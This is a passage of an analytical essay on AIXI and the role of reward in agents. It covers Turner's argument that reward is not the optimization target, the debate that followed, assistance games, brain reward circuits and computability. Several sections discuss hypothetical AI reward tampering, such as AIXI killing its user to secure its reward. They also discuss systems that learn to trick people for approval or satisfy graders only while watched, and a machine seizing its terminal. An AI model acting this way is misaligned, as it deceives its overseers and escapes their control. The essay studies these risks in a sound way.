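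Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions, because it might never produce the sequence that misleads it. Rewards are still part of the percepts, so they come from outside the agent.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine an agent's prediction of its own actions with the idea behind reflective oracles. Their agents hold beliefs about universes, each of which includes the agent, its way of learning, and everyone else. The researchers also construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

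An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory, even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent that gives probability s to the other player making the same choice expects 0.6s from cooperating and 0.2s + (1 − s) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if s is above 5/7, which includes the case of an exact copy, where s is 1.

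Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes leads an agent to believe that its choices go together with other agents' choices. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only a little over 1,000. They prove that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually settle into a pattern where each does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices go together with others' choices. Whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy remains contested. A critic can argue that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that each player would still do better to defect given what the other does.

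The agent now appears in its own hypotheses, but its goal is still to maximise the expected sum of the rewards that the environment sends. It could hold an accurate hypothesis in which its reward is a voltage on a wire a few centimetres from its processor. That hypothesis would help it avoid damaging the wire by accident, but also help it work out how to raise the voltage.

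## The case that reward shapes real agents without being their goal

A robot that has worked out how to raise the voltage on its reward wire will do so only if reward is its goal. AIXI has that goal by definition, but Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that trained systems mostly will not have it. Turner points out that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, and nothing in that procedure requires the resulting policy to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

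### One step of training

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy's parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" versions, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its world.

The smallest possible policy has two actions, Left and Right, and one adjustable score for each. It converts the scores into probabilities:

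$$P(\text{Left})=\frac{e^{s_L}}{e^{s_L}+e^{s_R}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy picks at random, happens to go Left, and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE then changes each score s by

$$\Delta s=\alpha\, r\,\frac{\partial \ln P(\text{Left})}{\partial s}$$

where r is the reward and α is the step size. The derivative measures how much a small increase in that score would raise the (logarithm of the) probability of the action just taken. It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for Left's score and −0.5 for Right's. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going Left rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

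A reward of 2 would have raised the probability of going Left to 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. The reward sets the size and direction of the change, but it does not appear in the formula the policy uses to choose. The scores are not predictions of reward either, since Left's score is 0.5 and going Left earned a reward of 1. If training stops here and somebody cuts the reward channel, the policy will still go Left 73 per cent of the time.

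AIXI chooses by comparing the rewards it expects. Suppose it sees a notice that Left will give no reward from now on and Right will give a reward of 1. If AIXI's experience supports trusting such notices, it goes Right at once. The two-score policy cannot read the notice. Going Left now gives a reward of 0, which leaves the policy unchanged, so it changes only when it happens to go Right and gets rewarded. A large network could read the notice, and training might have taught it to act on such notices, but one would have to show that it had.

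### What gets reinforced

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While doing this, the robot is mostly processing information about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the changes in its policy. Turner questions why it would then seize the button, since pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in bins. Everitt and colleagues' agent would decline for the same reason, because it scores every plan by its current reward function. However, a designer supplies that agent's function, while the robot would have to acquire its own through training.

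One objection is that training must favour policies that seek reward, because it keeps whatever earns reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Also, if the robot is rewarded exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours reaching the object, reaching red things and obtaining reward equally, as long as these aims lead to the same behaviour.

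Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world. Value iteration, an algorithm with this guarantee, keeps a table of how much reward each situation leads to and passes the values back from each situation to those that precede it. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present situation, and the agent would travel to get the drug. But people do not have to become addicts just because drugs are rewarding, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

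Turner also denies that reward measures how good an outcome is. A trainer who gives a robot a reward of 0.5 for lifting a bottle and 1 for putting it in the bin may only be teaching the task in stages, without thinking that lifting the bottle is half as good as binning it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, by contrast, the rewards define the goal.

He is less certain than his title suggests. He expects trained agents to place some weaker value on reward, and he suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. When he wrote the essay, he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now build their most capable systems. The central distinction was also not entirely new. Evan Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he had co-written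 three years earlier, already stated that nobody knew how to train an agent that really optimises a specified reward.

Turner grants that AIXI is an exception. He writes that it would always kill its user and then secure its own reward forever, unless the reward were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as its limit. The founders of AIXI Labs believe roughly the opposite about powerful learners with long horizons.

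### Planners and learners that see their rewards

Some real programs choose by predicted reward. A commenter on Turner's essay, jacob_cannell, gave the example of EfficientZero, which learns a model of its game and uses it to plan. He and Turner were discussing an agent that could eat a very rewarding blueberry but foresees that eating it would change what it wants. Turner thought such an agent might choose not to eat it, much as people avoid a vice. jacob_cannell found this bizarre. He argued that an agent able to predict how rewards will change it should also be able to predict the rewards themselves, and so would eat the blueberry.

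Turner accepts that "hardcoded planning agents" are exceptions, though he doubts that they will lead to human-level AI. Programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, only partly fit this exception. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, but it usually stops before the end of the game and uses a trained network to estimate how promising the position is. A search that reached the end would compare actual results, as AIXI does. When the search stops early, the choice of move depends on the network's estimates, which could be based on something that merely accompanied winning in training.

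Steve Byrnes, who thinks the human brain is a reinforcement learner with a model of the world, suggested that Turner should have claimed only that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Byrnes argued that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, and that the programs that solve it are too diverse for a claim about all of them. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it still implies that an agent trained on reward need not behave like AIXI.

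A policy with no built-in planner can also use reward to make its choices. For example, a network with memory might train on thousands of short games, each with two buttons. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the rewarding button varies from game to game. The network's weights stay fixed during a game, but it receives its past presses and their rewards as input. Its best policy is to press either button, stay with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch. Over ten presses this earns 9.5 on average, against 5 for a policy that ignores the rewards. The same kind of update that produced the two-score policy can therefore produce one that uses reward as evidence and, within these games, looks like an agent seeking it. Cohen's player, with fifty attempts at each unfamiliar video game, has to learn in a similar way.

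The network's behavior in these games doesn't imply that it would seek reward elsewhere. The games contain no task apart from earning reward, so they can't show which the network would pursue if a task and the reward required different actions. If a light always came on with the reward, the rule "press whatever turns on the light" would earn just as much.

Wei Dai described how a preference for reward might arise. An agent that receives its reward as an input and has learned to be curious might notice that the number varies with its own behaviour and wonder whether to try to raise it. Even if it usually decided against trying, training would favour any small change that made it decide to try. Quintin Pope objected that policy gradients reinforce only what the agent has actually tried, not what would earn reward if it did try. Matthew Gray answered that trying for reward once might be enough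 to start the habit.

The arithmetic supports both of them up to a point. In the two-score policy, a reward for going Right has no effect until the policy goes Right. But such a policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. A one-in-a-million action will turn up about once in a million attempts, which is rare for a robot but not very rare for software that trains in many copies at once.

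### Policies that understand their training

Paul Christiano replied more generally that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select for reward-seeking over time. The difference comes from errors in the reward. If a grader wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good work, a policy that aims at good work gets an average reward of 0.98 per job, while one that aims at the grader's approval and knows the grader's mistakes can get 1.

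Whether such a small difference decides the outcome depends on the size of the training steps. The two aims can be treated as the two actions in the earlier example. If the steps are small enough for chance to average out, the policy drifts towards the grader's approval. With a step size of 1, whichever aim the policy happens to act on first jumps to a probability of about 0.73. The policy is then more likely to act on that aim again, so that aim may win even if it earns slightly less.

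Byrnes suggested that early experience may teach an agent to want the task, because completing the task and obtaining reward may coincide in the first few examples. Once the agent is clever enough to tell them apart, it may deliberately avoid situations that would teach it to want reward. Turner endorsed a similar story, in which an AI trained on human approval first becomes honest. It later realises that tricking people would also earn approval, but avoids trying so that reward never reinforces the trick. Daniel Filan doubted that this avoidance would last, because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things. Lukas Finnveden thought the story least plausible where the reward differs slightly from the intended task almost everywhere, as when people rate the answers.

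Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs addresses Turner's argument in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). He concedes that today's systems do not receive rewards over a lifetime as AIXI does, but expects that to change. Developers want systems that work for weeks and keep learning, so updates based on reward would arrive many times during a task. A competent system could probably infer from these updates how well it was doing, so developers might as well show it the rewards. The question, he writes, is whether systems will "listen" to them.

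Wyeth considers three ways a system might stop pursuing reward as it became superintelligent. The mechanism that converts rewards into updates might change between training and deployment. The system might reflect on itself and drop reward as a goal, for instance on realising that rewards are just part of physics. Or its goal might have been a proxy all along, one that matched reward until the system met an unfamiliar situation.

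After discussions with Michael Cohen, he became less worried about the last two, particularly the proxy. He argues that neural networks are useful because they generalise well, and that to the extent they do, they should generalise somewhat like AIXI. If a change of date alone could alter a system's goal, we would expect it to break the system's abilities too.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robot that wants bottles in bins needs the same eyesight, grip and sense of direction as one that wants reward for putting them there. Its abilities can carry over perfectly to a new building where nobody gives rewards, and it will go on collecting bottles. Errors of skill tend to show up in training because they reduce reward, whereas pursuing a proxy that always goes with reward in training does not reduce it. Wyeth's argument therefore needs training so varied that every simple proxy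 fails somewhere. He describes a very wide range of tasks, but experiments on trained systems would have to show whether any actual range is wide enough.

In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), Wyeth relies less on reward being the goal. He accepts that models probably just follow context-specific rules of thumb on very short tasks, which he thinks is safe only because it is not very powerful. Training on long and varied tasks, he argues, strongly encourages AIXI-style exploration and planning for reward. He would not be reassured if a system learned something stranger whose behaviour was competitive with reward maximisation. That is a reasonable warning about danger, but it gives less support to AIXI as a prediction, because two agents that behave alike in training can behave differently once reward is no longer a guide to each agent's goals.

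### Reward as a message

When AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026, a commenter doubted that systems trained by popular methods would converge on AIXI. The commenter argued that people use reward to elicit a behaviour they have in mind, so reward is a message to the learner. In the problem AIXI solves, the agent only has to maximise the reward numbers, whether or not the sender meant anything by them.

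For example, a trainer wants a robot to go to a door ten steps away. She gives it 1 for every step towards the door and 0 for every step back. Walking straight there earns 10. If the robot has 100 steps, shuffling one step forward and one step back earns 50, so an agent that maximises reward would shuffle rather than walk to the door and stop. The trainer would presumably notice and change the rewards, but she would then need a scheme under which the robot always earns the most by doing what she meant. Such a scheme is easy to find for a weak player in a simple computer game, because the trainer wants a high score.

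The commenter was therefore not surprised by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's finding that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in their own reward. The agents in their paper solve a problem in which the reward does not have to work as a message.

He thinks useful AI systems solve a problem more like an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a single payoff that depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, and the machine has to work it out from instructions, corrections and behaviour. The drone that asks where you would like your sandwich is a simple example. In the robot's case, the trainer's reward of 1 for a step forward is evidence that she wants it at the door. If the robot is 95 per cent sure of this and 5 per cent sure that she wants it to shuffle, and satisfying her is worth 1, then going to the door is worth 0.95 and shuffling is worth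 0.05, regardless of the fifty rewards it could collect by shuffling.

According to the commenter, developers have already adapted their methods to this requirement. They pretrain a model and then reinforce its behaviour in separate episodes, using a reward channel that is relatively hard to tamper with. Episodes make it easier to judge what deserves reward, and pretraining on shared data may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. He grants that developers may move to longer horizons, but only if they find another way to make rewards reflect what they intend.

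This objection does little to undermine AIXI as the ideal solution to the problem Hutter posed. The shuffling robot does get more reward, and AIXI would understand the trainer, since its best hypotheses would include a good model of her. It would have no reason to do what she meant when something else would get more reward. An ideal player of assistance games would also share much of AIXI's design, since it would still need a prior over hypotheses, a way to revise them, and a way to plan. Dewey's agent, which weighs possible utility functions as AIXI weighs environments, already has roughly this form.

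The claim that Legg and Hutter's measure captures intelligence itself is weaker. On their scale, understanding what someone wants counts only to the extent that it brings reward, and acting on that understanding when it brings no reward lowers the score. Someone who thinks understanding and carrying out another person's wishes is a central use of intelligence could reasonably want a different scale.

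The argument is a stronger objection to AIXI when AIXI is treated as a prediction of what real systems will be like. Developers choose which training methods to keep, and they have good reason to abandon one that produces systems that ignore what the developers meant. More capable systems therefore need not be more like AIXI. But developers can act only on failures they notice, and they would have no such reason to abandon a method that produced a system that satisfied its graders whenever they were looking. The requirement that rewards work as messages therefore does not by itself determine what goals trained systems will have.

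As of mid-September 2026, the founders of AIXI Labs had replied to other readers under the announcement but not to this one. They told one of those other readers that they would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and, if anything, would argue against it.

Wyeth had anticipated part of the objection in May, arguing in *The hard core of alignment* that assistance games work only if the machine reliably identifies the right person and knows exactly how that person departs from perfect rationality. If the designers define the person as "whoever has access to this terminal", the machine may seize the terminal and serve itself. Having the machine learn the relationship instead is also difficult, because a machine competent enough to learn what people want by interacting with them may also be competent enough to interfere with its own training.

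The commenter doubts that understanding one's own hardware has to undermine this kind of learning. People know that everything they learn about others reaches them through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what others want. Wyeth remarks that humans somehow grow up to be nice. The two are closer on the main point than the exchange suggests, since Wyeth wonders whether the reinforcement learning framework misses the problem by assuming perfect alignment to the wrong thing, the process that yields the reward. He asks whether people could send machines richer messages than a number, perhaps by acting directly on a system's internal concepts, or whether every such message would be a more elaborate reward.

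The commenter asked for a sequence of agents that would bear on the disagreement. The sequence would start with something like today's episodic training, and each agent would solve a harder assistance game than the one before, until one stopped responding to what people mean and behaved like AIXI.

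## Does it matter where the reward is computed?

AIXI's environment sends it a reward, already computed as a number, with every observation. A trainer can also send a robot its reward, but a rat gets food, water and injuries from the world, and its brain works out how good or bad they are. If all animals compute their own rewards, AIXI might seem to model nothing in nature. The usual reply is that a reward can be computed inside the skull but outside the agent.

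### How a brain produces reward

Part of the computation depends on the state of the body. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of motivation, the drive is the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state. The reward of an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Suppose an animal's ideal state is 100 units of water in its body, and it drinks 4 units. If it had 90 units before, the drive falls from 10 to 6 and the reward is 4. If it had 98, it overshoots to 102, the drive stays at 2 and the reward is 0. If it already had 100, the drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4.

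*The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Trends in Cognitive Sciences, 2025) traces the primary reward of food and drink to signals that arise after swallowing and reflect the body's energy, nutrients and water. Earlier signals help the animal learn and plan ahead, but they do not sustain a behaviour on their own. The article concludes that standard reinforcement learning needs an account of how the body generates these rewards.

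People often describe dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release across much of the brain, as the reward signal. Its short bursts fit a different quantity better, the reward prediction error, which compares what the animal gets with what it expected:

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and V is the animal's estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned that juice follows the light, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

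Dopamine neurons behave much like this. They respond at first to unexpected juice and later to the light, and their activity falls below normal when expected juice does not come. However, in the simplest version of the model, juice that comes early should cause a burst at once and a dip at the usual time, but the neurons show only the burst. Other versions fit better. On this account, dopamine carries a teaching signal that the brain derives from reward, and r itself may not exist as a signal in any one place. It may be the combined effect of information that reaches the dopamine neurons from many brain areas.

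Something must still determine what counts as rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Steve Byrnes's answer, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets goals and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, supports this division with recent maps of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The preprint suggests that learning can expand by copying the same circuit many times, whereas each innate drive needs its own circuit.

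The variety of cells is indirect evidence, because the same structures also control reflexes such as swallowing, which need special circuits too. Experiments that stimulate particular groups of cells are more direct evidence, and in rodents they have produced thirst, itch, nausea and the drive to breathe.

The purpose of the resulting signals is less clear. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx proposes that an animal's expectations are really about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that reward signals are evidence about it. An animal built this way might discount a signal it had reason to distrust, whereas AIXI would not, because it maximises the signal itself.

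### Drawing the boundary inside the body

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the part of an animal that produces reward a critic. The critic plays the same role as Legg and Hutter's goal system, but Singh and his colleagues object to the usual diagram that places it in the outside world. They divide the learner's environment into an external part and an internal part. The internal part consists of the systems inside the animal but outside its learning system, including the critic. On their view, all rewards are therefore internal to the organism but still come from the learner's environment. They credit the warning about the usual diagram partly to the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

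This division follows the rule that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are part of its environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The circuit that makes food rewarding is too, because a hungry person cannot decide to find an empty plate satisfying. The rule concerns control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward arises and still find it hard to get, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The rule also excludes the self-rewarding agent that worried Legg and Hutter.

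A boundary that depends on control can move. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. Since the 1950s, researchers have let rats press a lever that sends current into their own brains, and at some sites, especially in part of the hypothalamus, the rats press for more. The rule still places the reward circuit outside the agent, because the rat gets the current only if the lever and wire work. The rule is less definite for a program that can write to the memory where its reward is stored, because writing there may be as direct as any other action it takes.

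AIXI avoids the uncertainty because its definition fixes the boundary between agent and environment in advance. The critic is part of the environment, so AIXI's actions can change what the critic does only in the way they can change anything else there.

### A reward function that differs from fitness

If evolution shaped the critic, one might expect it to reward whatever helps an animal reproduce. Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated agents. Each agent learns from a reward function r during its life, and a separate fitness function F scores its complete history h afterwards. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

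$$r^* := \arg\max_{r\in R}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here R is the set of reward functions under consideration. F is never a signal to the agent.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another for the whole life, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating ends hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

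The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward that each action brings in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it is not, although water doesn't directly contribute to fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some functions left the agent thirsty much less often but made drinking so attractive that it ate too little.

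The second experiment has two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it one step after opening the lid. In one version, food appears only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does before then can raise its fitness. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one penalised hunger by only 0.01 when a box was half open, compared with 0.05 in most other hungry states. With this function, the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. With the best fitness-based function, the agent had to wait until food appeared to start learning that opening boxes leads to it.

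Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something for its own sake. The agent's box-opening looks like this from the outside, and it arose from a search that selected only for fitness.

The results depend on the agents being limited. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it has, so the thirst penalty presumably helps by speeding up learning within one lifetime. An unlimited agent that knew how likely each environment was, and already maximised expected fitness, would not benefit from a different reward, because no other policy would have higher expected fitness. AIXI is unlimited but does not know how likely each environment is. It starts from the universal prior, so an evolved reward could still help it by carrying information about its ancestors' environments.

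### Why AIXI covers an internal critic

AIXI's equation does not require the reward to come from a trainer or from any particular place. Let w be a program that receives actions and prints observations, and let c be a critic, a program that reads a history and prints a number. One can join them into a single program q, which repeats these steps in every cycle t:

1. Read the agent's action aₜ.
2. Run w to obtain the observation oₜ.
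3. Run c on the history up to and including oₜ to obtain the reward rₜ.
4. Print oₜ and rₜ.

Since w and c are programs, so is q. AIXI's sum runs over all programs of this kind, so it already contains q. The length of q is at most the length of w, plus the length of c, plus some number k of bits for the instructions that join them:

$$2^{-\ell(q)} \ \ge\ 2^{-k}\,2^{-\ell(w)}\,2^{-\ell(c)}$$

If the critic reads something the agent can't see, such as blood sugar, the only change needed is that the program w passes that information to c without printing it. The rewards must lie within fixed limits and have finitely many digits, which AIXI's definition already requires. A world with chance events is a mixture of deterministic ones, as before.

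One can also redescribe the problem in the other direction. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) uses environments that return only observations. The agent's goal is a preference over histories, and under certain assumptions a function of its latest action and observation can represent that goal. AIXI's problem fits this form if the observation includes the reward and the function returns that reward.

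For critics that score histories, then, neither AIXI's mathematics nor its problems depend on whether the critic is inside or outside the skull. In principle, a critic made of neurons is as open to tampering as one made of cameras and wires, and a rat with a lever that stimulates its hypothalamus is in much the same position as an agent with a delusion box.

### A rule the agent already knows

The redescription shows that AIXI's hypotheses include one that fits the animal's situation, but not that AIXI initially gives it a high probability. An agent that can consult its critic only has to learn how the world works. AIXI also has to infer the critic, and a critic that takes 20 bits to specify can reduce the prior weight of the right hypothesis by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. The reduction is smaller if the critic shares parts with the program for the world.

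A factor of a million makes little difference to prediction. It adds at most about 20 bits to AIXI's total prediction error over its whole life, and twenty yes-or-no rewards could in principle be enough to identify one critic among a million. But the agent has to receive those rewards first. Suppose every sweet fruit so far has been rewarding, and the true critic makes an exception for one kind of berry. If the exception adds 20 bits to the critic's description and these are the only two hypotheses, AIXI gives the exception a probability of about one in a million and eats the berry. An agent that can query its critic about imagined situations may learn that the berry is bad without tasting it.

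Rats seem to do something like this. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, which they found repulsive. When experimenters later deprived them of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went to the lever and nibbled it, although it had never led to anything pleasant. A learner that knows its reward only from past rewards has no obvious reason to do that. An innate mechanism might raise the appeal of anything associated with salt, so the experiment doesn't prove that rats use their critics to evaluate imagined outcomes. But either mechanism gives the rat information that its past rewards did not contain.

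A defender of AIXI can put the same information into the prior, either by choosing a universal machine on which the animal's critic is a very short program or by excluding every hypothesis that has a different critic. The first removes most of the handicap, and the second removes all of it. But the ideal rat and the ideal caribou would then have different priors, so the scale of intelligence would be relative to a species as well as to a universal machine.

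Knowing the rule also changes what an agent can learn from a reward. In the earlier example with two environments, AIXI learned from a reward of 0.5 which environment it was in. An agent that computes its reward from the observation learns nothing further from the result, because the observation already contained the information. A pang of hunger, by contrast, gives the agent information about a part of the body that it cannot otherwise see.

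### A critic that changes

Animals' critics change over time. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, puberty, body fat and social dominance can all change the relative strength of innate drives. Injury can change them too. The redescription covers these changes, because c can apply one rule before an event and another afterwards.

AIXI would behave more strangely in such an environment, because it maximises the sum of the rewards the critic will issue, whatever rule the critic follows at the time. A child with AIXI's goal who understood puberty would care as much about her future adult rewards as about her present ones and would plan for both, which might be admirable foresight.

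Suppose a parent receives a reward of 0.7 a day from life with her children, and a safe pill would alter her critic so that she receives 0.9 a day for looking at a wall. Over 10,000 days, the pill would add 2,000 to her total, so AIXI in her position would take it. Many parents would refuse. Some of the modified agents described earlier would also refuse, because they judge the future by their present standards, but those agents no longer maximise the reward signal. Reward might still explain the parent's refusal if the thought of the pill were unpleasant enough to stop her, but her critic would then have to respond to what she is thinking.

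### A critic that reads thoughts

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the outside world. Nearly all reward functions in textbooks are behaviorist. He thinks the innate drives behind human sociality, morality and self-image are not behaviorist, because they also respond to what is going on in the person's mind.

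Suppose two children stand in a kitchen, see the same things and leave the biscuits alone. One had been planning to take a biscuit and felt guilty, which gave a reward of −0.2. The other had not thought of taking one and received a reward of 0. Their actions and observations are identical, so no function of those alone can give both rewards. The proof above assumed such a function, so it fails for these two children.

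We could rescue it by writing the child's own program into the critic. If the child's thoughts follow from her history, the critic can recompute them and reward her based on them. But each child would then need a different critic. The approach is also impossible for AIXI and AIXItl, because neither has a hypothesis that can run the agent itself.

The other way is to move the boundary between agent and environment further inwards. Reinforcement learning allows mental actions, such as choosing what to think about, so one can count thoughts as observations and place the machinery that produces them in the environment. The critic then scores an ordinary history of actions and observations again. But remembering, imagining and predicting now happen outside the agent, which only chooses among their results. AIXI would be a model of that choice, and people who ask about intelligence usually mean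 much more.

### Curiosity

Some forms of curiosity cause no difficulty. The reward for half-open boxes depends on the boxes and the agent's hunger, so an ordinary critic can compute it. Other forms depend on what the agent already knows. A common proposal is to reward an agent for surprise, measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability its model gave to what it just saw. In the earlier example of a coin that might be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, the first head had a probability of 1/2 and would earn a reward of 1. After four heads, the agent's model had changed, so a fifth head had a probability of 33/34 and would earn only about 0.04.

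A critic can compute such a reward if it contains a predictor of its own. It will reward whatever surprises that predictor, which may not surprise the agent. Suppose the critic's predictor considers all ten decimal digits equally likely at every step, and the agent watches a screen that shows the digits of π. The reward is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, for every digit. An agent that recognised π could predict each digit and would still receive 3.3 for it, so it might watch forever. If the reward depended on the agent's own predictions, it would soon fall close to zero. No environment in AIXI's sum can send AIXI a reward that depends on AIXI's own predictions, just as none can recompute its thoughts. The knowledge-seeking agent described earlier doesn't need the environment to send this reward, but only because the agent measures surprise itself.

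Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, propose a goal called interactivity, which depends even more closely on the agent. An agent has high interactivity if its behaviour keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that stops learning. If the copy's error over some period is 30 and the learner's is 10, the score is 20. A smaller agent that could not learn the pattern would score 0 for the same period.

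Their agent is part of a larger world and has limited capacity, which they prove limits its interactivity. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. When they tried to build such agents, deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they got larger. The world may or may not send these agents a reward. In AIXI's framework, the environment sends the same reward to all agents with the same history, whatever their capacity, so the framework cannot directly express the goal of interactivity.

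### Around the learner or around the animal

One can also draw the boundary around the whole animal. The reward is then the fitness function of Singh and colleagues, which scores histories from outside, and the animal's drives, dopamine and curiosity become parts of its policy. This is the best way to keep AIXI as a standard for judging agents. A rat's curiosity is then a method, and it is good to the extent that it raises fitness. But this standard cannot express goals that concern thoughts for their own sake. If someone wants to be free of envy, and not merely to act as if she were, no score on her actions and observations captures that goal.

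Where the reward is computed matters less for AIXI as a design to approximate than as a model of real intelligence. An engineer can write the critic as a program, tell the agent the reward rule from the start, and add a curiosity bonus computed from the agent's own model. AIXI's theory is little help in choosing that bonus, because it assumes unlimited computing power and the box experiment depends on how a limited agent learns.

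The problem is most serious when AIXI is used to predict behaviour, because the two boundaries give different predictions and animals do not reliably match either. Caribou time their migration by day length, while their food plants respond to temperature. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes how a warming climate has made the plants grow earlier while the caribou still migrate on the old dates. If caribou acted to maximise fitness, they would migrate earlier too. With the boundary around the learner, AIXI predicts that an animal will take any safe opportunity to raise its own reward signal. Rats pressing the lever fit that prediction, but a parent who refuses the pill does not. If she refuses because the thought of taking it is punishing, her critic takes her thoughts as input, and none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a critic that takes AIXI's own thoughts as input.

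## Do limited learners come closer to AIXI as they improve?

A parent who refuses the pill may differ from AIXI only because her brain is limited. If such differences shrink as learners become more capable, AIXI still describes where intelligence is heading. The founders of AIXI Labs believe roughly this about powerful reinforcement learners. No computer can run AIXI, but learners could still get steadily closer to it, and researchers have defined or built several that are meant to.

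### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI needs the combined weight of every program that reproduces its history. A computer can run all programs in rotation, giving each more and more time, and add a program's weight when it prints the right percepts. The total never falls, and it converges to the true value. Wyeth and Hutter describe such a quantity as one that a program can approximate from below. But a program may run for a billion steps without printing anything and then print the right percept, so the computer can't determine how much weight is still to be added.

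Predictions are harder, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far that reproduce the past and then print a 1 have a total weight of 1/16, and those that then print a 0 also total 1/16. The estimated probability of a 1 is 0.5. If a 3-bit program now finishes with a 1, the estimate rises to 0.75, and a later program may lower it again. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but the computer can't determine when they have become accurate. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable.

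AIXI's choice of action is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable. Ties illustrate the difficulty. If Left and Right have exactly the same value, their estimates can keep overtaking each other forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. A program can then keep its current choice unless another looks better by half the margin, and it will switch only a finite number of times. Leike and Hutter show that a version of AIXI with such a margin is limit-computable.

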